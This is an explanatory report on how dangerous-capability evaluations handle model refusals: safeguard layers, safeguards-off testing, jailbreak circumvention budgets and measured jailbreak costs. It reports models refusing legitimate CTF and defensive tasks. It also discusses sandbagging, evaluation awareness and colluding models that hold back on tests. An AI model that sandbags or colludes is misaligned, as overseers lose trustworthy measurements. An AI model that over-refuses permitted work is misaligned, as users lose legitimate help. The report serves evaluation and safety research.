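# Bypassing Model Refusals When Measuring Dangerous Capabilities

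## Why refusals are a problem for capability tests

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause large-scale harm, such as breaking into a power company's network or making a pathogen. Developers train their models to decline such requests, and often put filters around them. A refusal is a run in which the model or a filter declines the task instead of attempting it. Unless the evaluator separates refusals from failed attempts, a model that refuses a hacking task gets the same score as a model that cannot do it.

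In runs from July 2026, *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested a range of models on the 39 exercises of Cybench, a public collection of capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs). In a CTF, the solver attacks a small test system and proves success by finding a hidden string. Each model got three runs per exercise, 117 in all. The runs used a harness, the software that hands over the task, runs the model's commands and checks its answer. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, refused all 117 runs before issuing any commands, so the harness recorded a success rate of 0%. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model (anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network), refused nothing and scored 86.4%.

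Kassianik and colleagues attribute Fable 5's zero to a policy filter, so they reject reading its last place in those results as a measure of hacking skill. Fable 5 also scored 88.4% on their defensive benchmark, where an agent investigates a recorded intrusion through its logs, and refused in only 5 of 93 runs. That score doesn't prove it could have solved the CTFs, since reading logs and writing exploits are different work. But the zero isn't evidence either way, because Fable 5 didn't attempt the CTFs.

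### What the tests are for, and who runs them

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers and users intended, from dangerous capability evaluations, which measure what the model lets a particular actor accomplish beyond what that actor could already do with existing tools. Under this distinction, a refusal is information about the model's behaviour, so recording it as a zero in a capability table presents an alignment result as a capability result.

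Developers run capability tests partly to find out whether a new model has crossed a threshold in their safety frameworks. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that these thresholds are hard to set in the cyber domain because attackers and defenders use the same skills to find flaws. Refusals add to the difficulty, since a model that scores zero because it refused the tasks can be judged to be below a threshold it has already crossed.

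Government institutes also test models. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has a suite of narrow cyber tasks that range in difficulty from what a technically minded novice could manage to expert work. It also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model attempts a multi-step attack. Outside companies and researchers run tests as well. Irregular runs CTF-style evaluations of OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's account of a testing incident in July 2026. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), from the RAND research institute, describes a test of Claude-based agents on a set of CTFs that many human participants in an earlier study had failed to solve. The agents solved each one in under an hour with little guidance. Refusals affect these groups differently, because a developer can change the model while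 an outside researcher may have only the product any customer can buy.

### Where a refusal comes from

A safeguard is anything that stops a capable model from giving harmful help, including trained refusals, classifiers, access limits, and monitoring. A refusal can arise at any of three layers.

At the innermost layer, the developer has trained the model itself to decline certain requests. The model writes these refusals in its own words, sometimes partway through a task.

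A model may have a safety classifier, a separate model that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Fable 5's classifiers for offensive cybersecurity and biology check every request. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for Anthropic's customers, describes them as deliberately conservative, enough that harmless technical work sometimes triggers them.

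The outermost layer is the access rule, which sets what users may do based on who they are. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* lists three levels of access, with the most permissive reserved for specialised work such as authorised penetration testing. Anthropic's similar scheme went from one access level to three on 6 October 2026, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*. Under such rules, the evaluator's account status is a test condition, just like the time limit or the tools.

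It matters which layer was active, because lifting one may leave the others standing. OpenAI has published figures that show this. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports how often its models complete requests for advanced offensive work, such as building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of them. With an access level called Daybreak Blue the figure was 2.0%. That level removes the system-level safeguards, but Sol itself still refuses some requests, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reported. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a variant for vetted security professionals, completed 95.0%. On these requests, then, nearly all of the refusing seems to come from the model's training, and taking away the outer filters barely shows. (The measure is OpenAI's own, and its purpose is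 to track refusals, so a high figure is weak evidence that the answers would work.)

The Cybench runs suggest the opposite. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 runs and scored 9.4%, but it scored 87.2% after the evaluators' account passed a verification check at OpenAI. Kassianik and colleagues do not attribute the whole increase to verification, because the date and possibly the provider's systems had also changed. If verification did make most of the difference, the outer layers were blocking ordinary CTFs, while trained refusals block the more alarming requests. An evaluator who knew only that the model refused could not have predicted either result.

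Logs do not always show what refused a request or which model answered it. Anthropic's interface returns the same code, "refusal", whether a classifier blocked the request or the model declined it, and the field that names the classifier can be empty. The Cybench harness searched for stock phrases of apology or inability and for the provider's filter flags, and it stopped a run at the first match. A customer can also set Fable 5 so that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers whatever the classifiers block. Bricken and colleagues warn that usage statistics filed under the requested model will then be wrong. The error could be large in a capability test. Opus 4.8 scored 76.2% on the same Cybench tasks, so an evaluator who had that setting on and kept careless records might have credited Fable 5 with about 76% instead of zero, though neither score would have measured Fable 5's own capability.

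### Three questions behind one score

A single success rate can stand for any of three quantities. The first is underlying capability, which is what the model could do if it tried and nothing blocked it. The second is as-deployed performance, which is what a user gets from the released product with its safeguards on. The third is the effort it takes to get from as-deployed performance to underlying capability. An evaluator can only state this effort relative to a circumvention budget, which is the hours, skill, access and number of tries allowed for getting past safeguards.

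Sol's 9.4% comes from eleven solved runs, which were the only runs that did not end in refusal. These were quite possibly the tasks that looked least like attacks. The figure is accurate for what an unverified customer got from the product that month, but badly wrong as a measure of Sol's skill. It also doesn't show how hard a determined customer would have had to work to get more.

A biology study gives partial information about all three quantities. For *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) wrote fifty multiple-choice questions on biosecurity and kept only those that safety-trained models refused and that several capable, willing models answered the same way. GPT-5 got 1.3% right when asked directly, far below chance, and 50.6% under the most successful attack they tried, which allowed twelve calls to the model per question. The direct score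 describes the product, and the gap between the scores describes the safeguards at that budget. GPT-5's underlying capability remains unknown, though it is presumably no lower than the attacked score suggests. The smaller o3-mini got 77.7% when asked directly, but the difference between the two models' direct scores doesn't measure a difference in their knowledge of biology.

What an evaluator needs to measure depends on the threat. Someone who steals a model's weights is not subject to the classifiers and access rules around it, so tests for that threat need to measure the model's underlying capability. Tests for misuse by ordinary customers need to include the safeguards, because those customers would encounter them.

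### Four ways past a refusal

Evaluators who want an attempt instead of a refusal have four routes:

- The developer switches safeguards off. It supplies a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without training to refuse harmful ones, or it disables the classifiers for the evaluator; either way this is safeguards-off testing.
- The evaluator restates the task as authorised work, for instance by explaining that the target is a practice system.
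- The evaluator uses a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets it past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful tasks.
- Someone who holds the weights changes them, by fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) or by editing out the model's capacity to refuse.

Restatement and jailbreaks leave the safeguards in place, and both are circumvention attempts: efforts to get a task done despite them.

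Restating the request sounds like the mildest method, and sometimes a new preamble is enough. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which three frontier models refused one request and complied with another that asked for identical actions. But an evaluator who truthfully describes a sanctioned test may see more refusals than one who leaves the explanation out. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 real examples from a student cyber-defence competition, where every request was legitimate. In a post on that work, Scale Labs reports that removing the statements of authorisation from refused prompts lowered the refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7%.

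The more forceful ways of bypassing refusals can damage the capability being measured. A jailbreak can itself reduce the quality or correctness of answers, a loss known as the jailbreak tax. Changing the model's weights carries a similar risk. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* cautions that removing refusals from a frontier-scale model is an uncertain process that often degrades its performance. A low score after a jailbreak or a weight change could again be mistaken for a lack of ability.

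### Where the practice came from

Developers encountered this problem early and solved it in their own tests by using models that did not refuse. In a study of biological threats that OpenAI published in January 2024, the expert participants used a research version of GPT-4 that would answer risky biology questions directly.

Two months later METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests how far AI models can act on their own, published guidelines for elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance through tools, prompting, extra attempts or fine-tuning. The guidelines sort failed runs by cause. Some failures are "real", such as wrong reasoning about a hard technical concept. The evaluator tries to fix these on practice tasks but accepts any that remain in the final test. Others are "tradeoffs", where a fix that helps on one task may hurt on others. The rest are "spurious" failures, which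 can change the score a great deal but are unrelated to underlying capability and can be removed with a small fix that works on all tasks. METR lists "ethical refusals" as spurious, along with software bugs that cut off the instructions, because it expected a small amount of fine-tuning to remove them.

Because a refusal counts as a spurious failure under METR's guidelines, an evaluator who follows them may not leave it in the final score. The evaluator can fix the cause and rerun the task, patch over the failure and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. METR's reasons for this rule were that someone might steal or modify a model, that nobody can put a firm upper limit on what clever prompting will achieve, and that a developer might tune a model to fail the particular tasks in a test.

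Counting a refused run as a success is a generous rule, since nobody has seen the model do the task. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that this method may overestimate capability if evaluators wrongly treat failures as spurious. METR also described its 2024 recommendations as informed guesses that it had not yet tried in a full evaluation. The recommendations fit some refusals better than others. Fine-tuning can remove a refusal that comes from the model's weights, but not one imposed by a classifier or an access rule. An outside evaluator without the weights cannot use fine-tuning, so for them a refusal may be the hardest failure in the test to fix.

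Evaluators now take three positions on how to handle refusals. One is to test with safeguards off, which requires the developer's cooperation; *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* asks developers to give outside evaluators at least a helpful-only model with no filters running. Another is to try to circumvent the safeguards in every evaluation, because real attackers will try too. The third is to leave the safeguards on and count refusals as part of the result, because most users, including malicious ones, will be using the released product.

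## The case for testing with safeguards switched off

With safeguards off, the evaluator has few refusals to bypass, so a failed run is much more likely to mean that the model lacks the skill. Supporters of this approach think risk decisions should start from what the model could do without safeguards, because the safeguards may not hold for as long as the model exists.

Safeguards sometimes fail. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, every system AISI had tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, which is a big improvement but still less than a day's work for a skilled team. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused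 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But newer models aren't always harder to jailbreak. OpenAI's safety document for the GPT-6.2 models, which the writer Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports "regressions in jailbreak resistance" that led the company to adjust what the models refuse.

An attacker can also bypass safeguards by stealing the model's weights. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to protecting their models against theft and unauthorised release, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). Attackers can instead wait for an open-weight model of similar skill. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cited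 UK AISI in putting that wait at four to six months. AISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well on its narrow cyber tasks as the best models released four months earlier.

Estimates of that lag are only useful if the closed models attempt the tasks. TechInformed reported on a comparison in which government agencies tested closed American models, with their system-level safeguards disabled, against Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. One set of 41 tasks involved flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most capable closed models ran code of their own choosing in 20 of the 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. If the closed models had refused the tasks, much of that gap could have been missing from the results.

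Developers also change safeguards on purpose, and they can do it overnight without changing the model, as Anthropic did when it rewrote an access scheme in October 2026. A score obtained under the old safeguards may then be out of date, but a measurement of the model's underlying capability still holds.

Testing without safeguards fits company thresholds, which describe what a model can do. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. Frontier Model Forum points out that the companies that decide whether a model has crossed such a threshold also decide which safeguards are sufficient. If refusals counted in the first decision, a developer could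 conclude that a model needs no extra safeguards because its existing ones lowered its score.

### AISI's reasons

The British institute AISI explained its practice in its *Incident Report* on tests in July 2026, during which AI agents acted against real people and organisations. As a trusted testing partner, AISI can disable developers' cyber classifiers, and it does so to elicit a model's underlying capabilities. It also gave the agents open internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. AISI describes these choices as common practice in frontier AI evaluations.

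AISI had an interest in presenting the set-up as normal, because the set-up had contributed to the incident. The Kimi K3 comparison gives some independent support to the claim that disabling safeguards is normal. Since July, AISI has also treated internet access differently from disabled safeguards. It now requires a justification for internet access, but the changes it announced do not include leaving classifiers on. It later ran tests on a range called Zero Energy with the internet off and the safeguards still disabled.

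### Zero Energy

AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it over five months with help from the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security. The network has three Active Directory forests (groups of machines and accounts managed with Microsoft's software), one each for corporate, management and research systems. Its defences include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on individual machines. AISI did not plant a route to the goal, and the NCSC's reviewers did not find a complete one, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

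Each model started on a machine with network access but no credentials for the company's domains. AISI told it to recover the hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the main administrator account in the research domain, and gave it no hints.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and that an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

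For comparison, no model had completed The Last Ones, an easier AISI range, until the spring of 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first to do so, finishing the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI disclosed that the models' safeguards were disabled during the Zero Energy runs, whereas the public versions have guardrails against cyberattacks. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a customer could have got from the released product. Open-weight models will come without OpenAI's filters, so the results are relevant to Haigh's forecast that such models will probably have comparable skills during 2027.

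Other conditions limit what the runs show about real networks. No security staff watched the network or responded to the attack, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because the feature did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. Haigh cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

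AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). More computing time, better software around the model or a human partner might each have improved the results. But a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services from their starting machine without first compromising the outward-facing hosts. The results are a floor for what the models can do with that access, but they don't show how often the models would succeed in the setup AISI intended.

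Sol's failures are harder to interpret. Its training makes it refuse most advanced offensive requests even without the outer filters, so some of the failures could have been refusals if AISI's runs left that training in place. Help Net Security and Mathur report the failures but give no count of refusals. Refusal probably doesn't explain all of them. AISI ran Sol 35 times on two other ranges in July with the classifiers off, and said the overwhelming majority of runs in that exercise, across all models, went as intended.

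### What a safeguards-off score can rule out

A success on a range shows that the model can do the task, but to release a model, a developer usually needs evidence that it can't do anything much worse than the evaluators saw. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines when a test can supply that evidence. It defines a capability evaluation as a test that produces an upper bound on some measure of harm that a particular model won't exceed in a particular deployment. AISI's floor is a lower bound, so it can show that a model has crossed a threshold, but a low score on the same test couldn't show that a model is safely below it.

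The bound depends on evaluators having at least as much skill and labour as the attackers they stand in for. This is fairly easy to judge while the model and its surroundings stay fixed, but much harder once anyone can download the model and a whole research community can improve on it. The bound could also fail if the model does something in deployment that it didn't do in the test, and Redwood compares two ways of ruling that out.

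The more convenient method is to prompt a helpful-only model, since the same model can be used for many tests. The evaluator has to list the reasons the model might do worse in the test than in use, then argue that helpful-only training has removed most of them. Redwood's list includes an aversion to harm that survives the training, a habit of imitating what a human would do, and sandbagging, where the model deliberately underperforms to seem less dangerous. Training can correct a habit that appears across many tasks, but it has no opportunity to correct a model that sandbags only on the few tests that matter most.

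Evaluators who rely on prompting therefore need a separate reason to think that targeted sandbagging is unlikely. They might show that the model can't work out how to sandbag, that its scores follow the trend set by earlier models, or that it does better on easy tasks than on hard ones. When Redwood published the argument, its author thought models weren't yet capable of targeted sandbagging, so prompting would be enough. That assumption is now harder to rely on. In the document that Zvi quotes, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness (recognising when it is being tested) than GPT-6 Astra had. A model would need this awareness to sandbag selectively, though having it doesn't mean that the model is sandbagging.

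The alternative is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself, then measure it on tasks held back from training. This can remove sandbagging, provided the model also sandbags on the training tasks and the training penalises it for doing so. Redwood notes that removing refusals takes very few examples.

The method can fail when there are too few tasks. In Redwood's example, a developer has ten dangerous tasks and puts five in the training set and five in the test set. Collusion between models falls in the test set, and the model holds back only on that task, so nothing in training corrects it. Developers may also deliberately keep the two sets apart to avoid teaching the model a skill it didn't have, which makes it easier for the model to behave differently on each.

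The training signal can also be flawed. Human demonstrations may be worse than the model's own best approach. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human participants, so teaching them to work like the humans might have held them back. Reinforcement learning rewards good results instead of imitation, but a model could avoid trying its best strategies, and then training would never reward them.

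Developers can check their elicitation methods by building a model that hides a skill and seeing whether fine-tuning brings it back. This is useful evidence, although a model that learned to hide skills on its own might hide them differently. Switching safeguards off removes the refusals, but evaluators still have to do the rest of the elicitation work.

### Whether the tested model matches the released one

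A helpful-only model may still refuse some tasks. Redwood suggests including some dangerous tasks in the helpful-only training, which will probably remove the remaining aversion. Evaluators can also count refusals and report them separately from failed attempts. A few refusals can't change the result much, but if there are many, the model isn't really helpful-only for that kind of task. The developer can then train it further, as OpenAI did when it trained refusals out of its open-weight model gpt-oss.

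A helpful-only model may also differ in skill from the released model, because the two have had different training. Evaluators can check for this by running both on harmless tasks that draw on similar abilities, such as debugging or reading logs. Matching scores would be reassuring, but the comparison can't cover the dangerous tasks themselves, because the released model refuses them, and the two may differ most on those tasks.

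Disabling only the classifiers avoids this problem because the weights are the same as in the product, but the trained refusals remain. Evaluators with enough access could run both versions. Even then, the released model may differ from the one tested, since developers can change a model after a pre-release test. Diario TI reported, for example, that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on 10–13 November.

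### Who can get such a model

AISI can disable classifiers because developers trust it as a partner. Most outside evaluators get less access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that evaluators can often only send queries and read the outputs, and that they get days with a model when they need weeks. Even AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators with no access before release have to test the commercial product.

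Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help carry out a cyberattack, and that attackers could benefit if evaluators' findings about a classifier's weaknesses leaked. They think developers can manage these risks with temporary accounts, audit trails and contracts, as other industries do. Developers can also let evaluators use a helpful-only model through an interface, without giving them the weights.

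At least one developer, xAI, claims to have given outside testers a helpful-only or base model with no filters, for more than five weeks in the longest case. It made the claim in a survey response published in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), but didn't name the testers, so others can't easily check it.

The EU Code goes some way towards asking for tests with safeguards switched off. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), adequate access for evaluators under the Code can include the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations, and the Code also asks developers for elicitation methods that minimise underperformance and match the abilities of likely misusers. A developer would struggle to meet that elicitation standard with a model that keeps refusing.

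None of this gives an outside evaluator a firm right to an unsafeguarded model. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. They propose three levels of access. The lowest, which they match to the Code's "best practice", requires only queries to the model and minimal information about it. Developers can also comply with the EU's AI Act without following the Code. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the European Commission can start demanding access to models, but that power belongs to the regulator. Evaluators without a developer's cooperation still have to decide what to do when the released product refuses.

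## The case for making circumvention attempts a standard part of evaluation

An attacker who gets a refusal can rephrase the request, look for a jailbreak online, or switch to another model. An evaluator who only records the refusal has measured what the model gives to someone who asks once and gives up. Few people who want to break into a network or make a pathogen are likely to give up so soon, so supporters of this position want evaluators to attempt circumvention whenever a model refuses in a dangerous capability evaluation.

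A model's refusals of direct requests can be a poor guide to what a persistent attacker would get. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request they made directly, but low-skill attempts to bypass its refusals, which took 15 to 150 minutes, succeeded almost every time.

Attempting circumvention is also the only way for an evaluator who can't get the safeguards switched off to learn whether a model can do what it refuses to do. It may be necessary even with a supposedly unrestricted model. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) cites cyber tests that Meta described as running "without guardrails", in which the models kept refusing.

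Even an evaluator who has a helpful-only model has a reason to attack the released one. Bowen and colleagues think that if a model shows dangerous skills with its safeguards off, the developer may still be able to sell restricted access to it safely, provided the released version reliably refuses dangerous requests. Testing with the safeguards off can't show how much effort it would take to get past those refusals.

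Some developers already accept the principle. Under their frameworks, OpenAI aims to approximate the high end of what attackers could elicit, and Microsoft bases the resources it devotes to elicitation on those that attackers have. In comments on draft US guidance, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) said developers should teach their red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) common ways to bypass safeguards and have them work in realistic deployment conditions.

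The extra work is small when a model doesn't refuse. Brown and colleagues found that two Claude models from 2024 and 2025 answered more than 99.9% of the questions in a leading misuse dataset. But Fable 5 refused every Cybench run in July 2026, which suggests that evaluators can no longer count on low refusal rates in cyber evaluations.

### Setting a circumvention budget

A circumvention attempt has no natural end, so without a limit, two evaluators could report opposite results on the same model because one tried for longer. To set the limit, the evaluator specifies an attacker and works out how much time, skill and access that attacker would have, and how many attempts they could make.

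*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes a way to do the first part. It describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Evaluators would match their effort to the attacker's sophistication and register that match before they start, much as medical researchers register a trial's analysis plan. They might try only prompt-based jailbreaks for a basic attacker. For an expert, they could also fine-tune the model and systematically optimise prompts.

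Zhang also cites an attacker profile from RAND's work on the theft of model weights, which describes one person proficient in information security with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment. To simulate this attacker, an evaluator might hire one experienced penetration tester for 120 hours, provide an ordinary paid account, and cap the number of tries at what $10,000 would buy. Simulating a curious novice with a free weekend would require a much smaller budget and probably a tester with no security training.

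Most developers haven't described their attackers closely enough for an outsider to do this. Zhang surveyed the safety policies of twelve developers. Magic was unusually specific, describing an attacker at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million in computing. Others used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

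The number of tries alone can change whether an evaluation finds a way past a model's safeguards. If each try has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1%, five tries give about a 5% chance of success and a hundred give about 63%. Real tries aren't independent, because people learn from their failures, so the formula probably underestimates a patient attacker's chance of success.

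UK AISI reported in 2026 that raising the cap on an agent's computing power changes both its measured capability and how fast frontier capabilities appear to improve. Limiting the effort evaluators put into bypassing refusals could easily affect both measurements too.

To compare models, the evaluator has to spend the same resources on each but should be free to use them differently, because an attack that works on one model can fail completely on another. In the biology tests by Brown and colleagues, the most effective attack against Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised its score from 15.0% to 67.3% but did not raise GPT-5's. An evaluator who had tried only that attack would have thought GPT-5's safeguards could not be bypassed, although another attack using the same number of calls bypassed them on about half the questions.

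The evaluator should also log every attempt, including failures, with the time and money it took and what it got out of the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a red-teaming programme that does part of this. Participants get eight harmful queries and try to find one strategy that works on all of them, then submit their attempts with their own estimates of how long each took to develop. Graders compare the model's answers with those of a model without safeguards. Self-reported hours are easy to get wrong, so recording the time as the work happens would be better.

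The last part of the budget is a stopping rule chosen in advance. If evaluators can stop whenever they like, they can make a model look safe by quitting early or unsafe by continuing until something works. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) formalizes such a rule for AI agents. The paper limits the number of strategies an attacker may try and the number of turns within each, then estimates the probability of a jailbreak within those limits.

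It does this with survival analysis, the statistics that medical researchers use to study the time until an event such as a relapse. A harmful task that nobody has unlocked by the end of the budget counts as "no jailbreak yet" rather than "no jailbreak possible". The resulting curve shows how many tasks the attacker has unlocked after each amount of effort. Two evaluators with different budgets can then compare their results at any amount of effort they both reached.

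For a capability test, the rule should also cover what happens after a bypass. A bypass only gets the model to attempt the task, and the jailbreak itself may have made that attempt worse, so the evaluator needs enough budget left to let the model finish and to repeat the run.

### No standard protocol

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, is an obvious place to look for a protocol. It recommends five steps. The developer:

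1. states what its safeguards must prevent, ideally naming the attackers it has in mind;
2. lists the safeguards it plans to use;
3. gathers evidence that they work, from red-teaming among other sources, and brings in third parties to collect or assess it;
4. plans regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks will appear;
5. decides whether all of this is enough.

The post that introduces these steps doesn't specify hours, skill level or number of attempts. The process is meant to judge safeguards, so it doesn't produce a capability score. AISI followed the post in May 2025 with *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which presents an example safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy) for safeguards against misuse.

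*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research group FAR.AI, uses something closer to a fixed budget. The team combined 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,500 candidate jailbreaks. A computer picked 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. The team tested the same candidates on each model in stages, so that only the promising ones reached the full set of 360 harmful requests. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five fields, which included biology and cyber.

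This test is repeatable, but it differs from the budget described above. Timm and colleagues didn't derive the 1,500 candidates from a named attacker's time or money. They also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses because running them at this scale would have cost too much, though a determined attacker could afford to run one against a single model. They tested the models in conversation, without tools, so the results can't show whether a jailbroken model could finish a CTF.

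Elsewhere the limits vary widely. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reviewed the instructions for earlier exercises and found that human testers were given from 30 minutes to two weeks. Some organisers also capped the length of messages, in one case at 30 words, or gave no points to attacks that took too many turns. Such limits keep a competition fair, but a criminal doesn't have to follow them. There is no standard circumvention budget yet, so an evaluator who wants one has to decide how much time, how many turns and what message length to allow.

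### What circumvention costs

The rise from minutes to hours that UK AISI reported comes from tests of two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. In both tests, the testers sought help with biological misuse. On the earlier system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a public vulnerability. On the later one, the testers had to develop a new universal jailbreak, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

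Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and AISI's other results were uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems. Safeguards were often much easier to bypass for requests outside biology, even on the same model. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI thinks the effort a developer puts into its defences matters most.

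AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks for agents. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version, so the six-hour figure applies to the safeguards before the update.

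Timm and colleagues measured how much it cost to find a universal jailbreak by random search in July 2026. It cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and someone without it would pay more.

Skill made a large difference on two of the models. Of the 1,000 random candidates, 63 (6.3%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 (1.8%) for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 500 that the red-teamer designed, 385 (77%) were universal for Grok and 231 (46%) for Gemini. Neither set produced a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

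All of these counts may be too low, especially in biology. When Timm and colleagues checked their automated graders against human judgments, they found that the graders had missed 33% of successful biology jailbreaks. If the misses fall evenly across requests, the graders would count a jailbreak that worked on every biology request as successful on only about two-thirds of them, below the 75% mark.

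At the other extreme, OpenAI devoted more than 700,000 GPU hours, in Nvidia A100 equivalents, to an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. A single A100 would need about 80 years to do that much work. Few outside evaluators could match this, but a person with a fresh idea could still find something the search missed.

These figures all come from specialists or their tools. AISI predicts that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a comparable jailbreak. One might have expected two studies of novices to test this prediction.

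One is RAND's work on cyber. The human participants in the original study had eight hours and chatbots from August 2025, but RAND's summary gives no count of refusals, so it's unclear whether safeguards contributed to their failures. When Sperisen and colleagues repeated the tasks with agents, they used plain prompts that drew on no real hacking knowledge, and solving all the CTFs cost less than $20 in total. Getting past refusals can't have taken an attacker much effort on those models and tasks, but a novice who tried the same thing with Fable 5 that July might have got nothing.

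The other study, described by Zhang, was a biology experiment from March 2026. Novices with access to several frontier models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only internet search. But Zhang gives no figure for how often safeguards stopped the participants, and we can't tell from the average gain whether they had to work around refusals or rarely met any. Future studies could easily settle this by logging each refusal a participant meets and what the participant does next.

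### When the attempt fails

The main weakness of this approach is that a failed attempt shows only that its budget was too small. For example, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, but Timm and colleagues found none when they ran 1,500 candidates against the same model at the end of June. OpenAI's updates may explain part of the difference. The methods also differed, since AISI's testers could develop an attack for this model while FAR.AI's candidates were fixed in advance.

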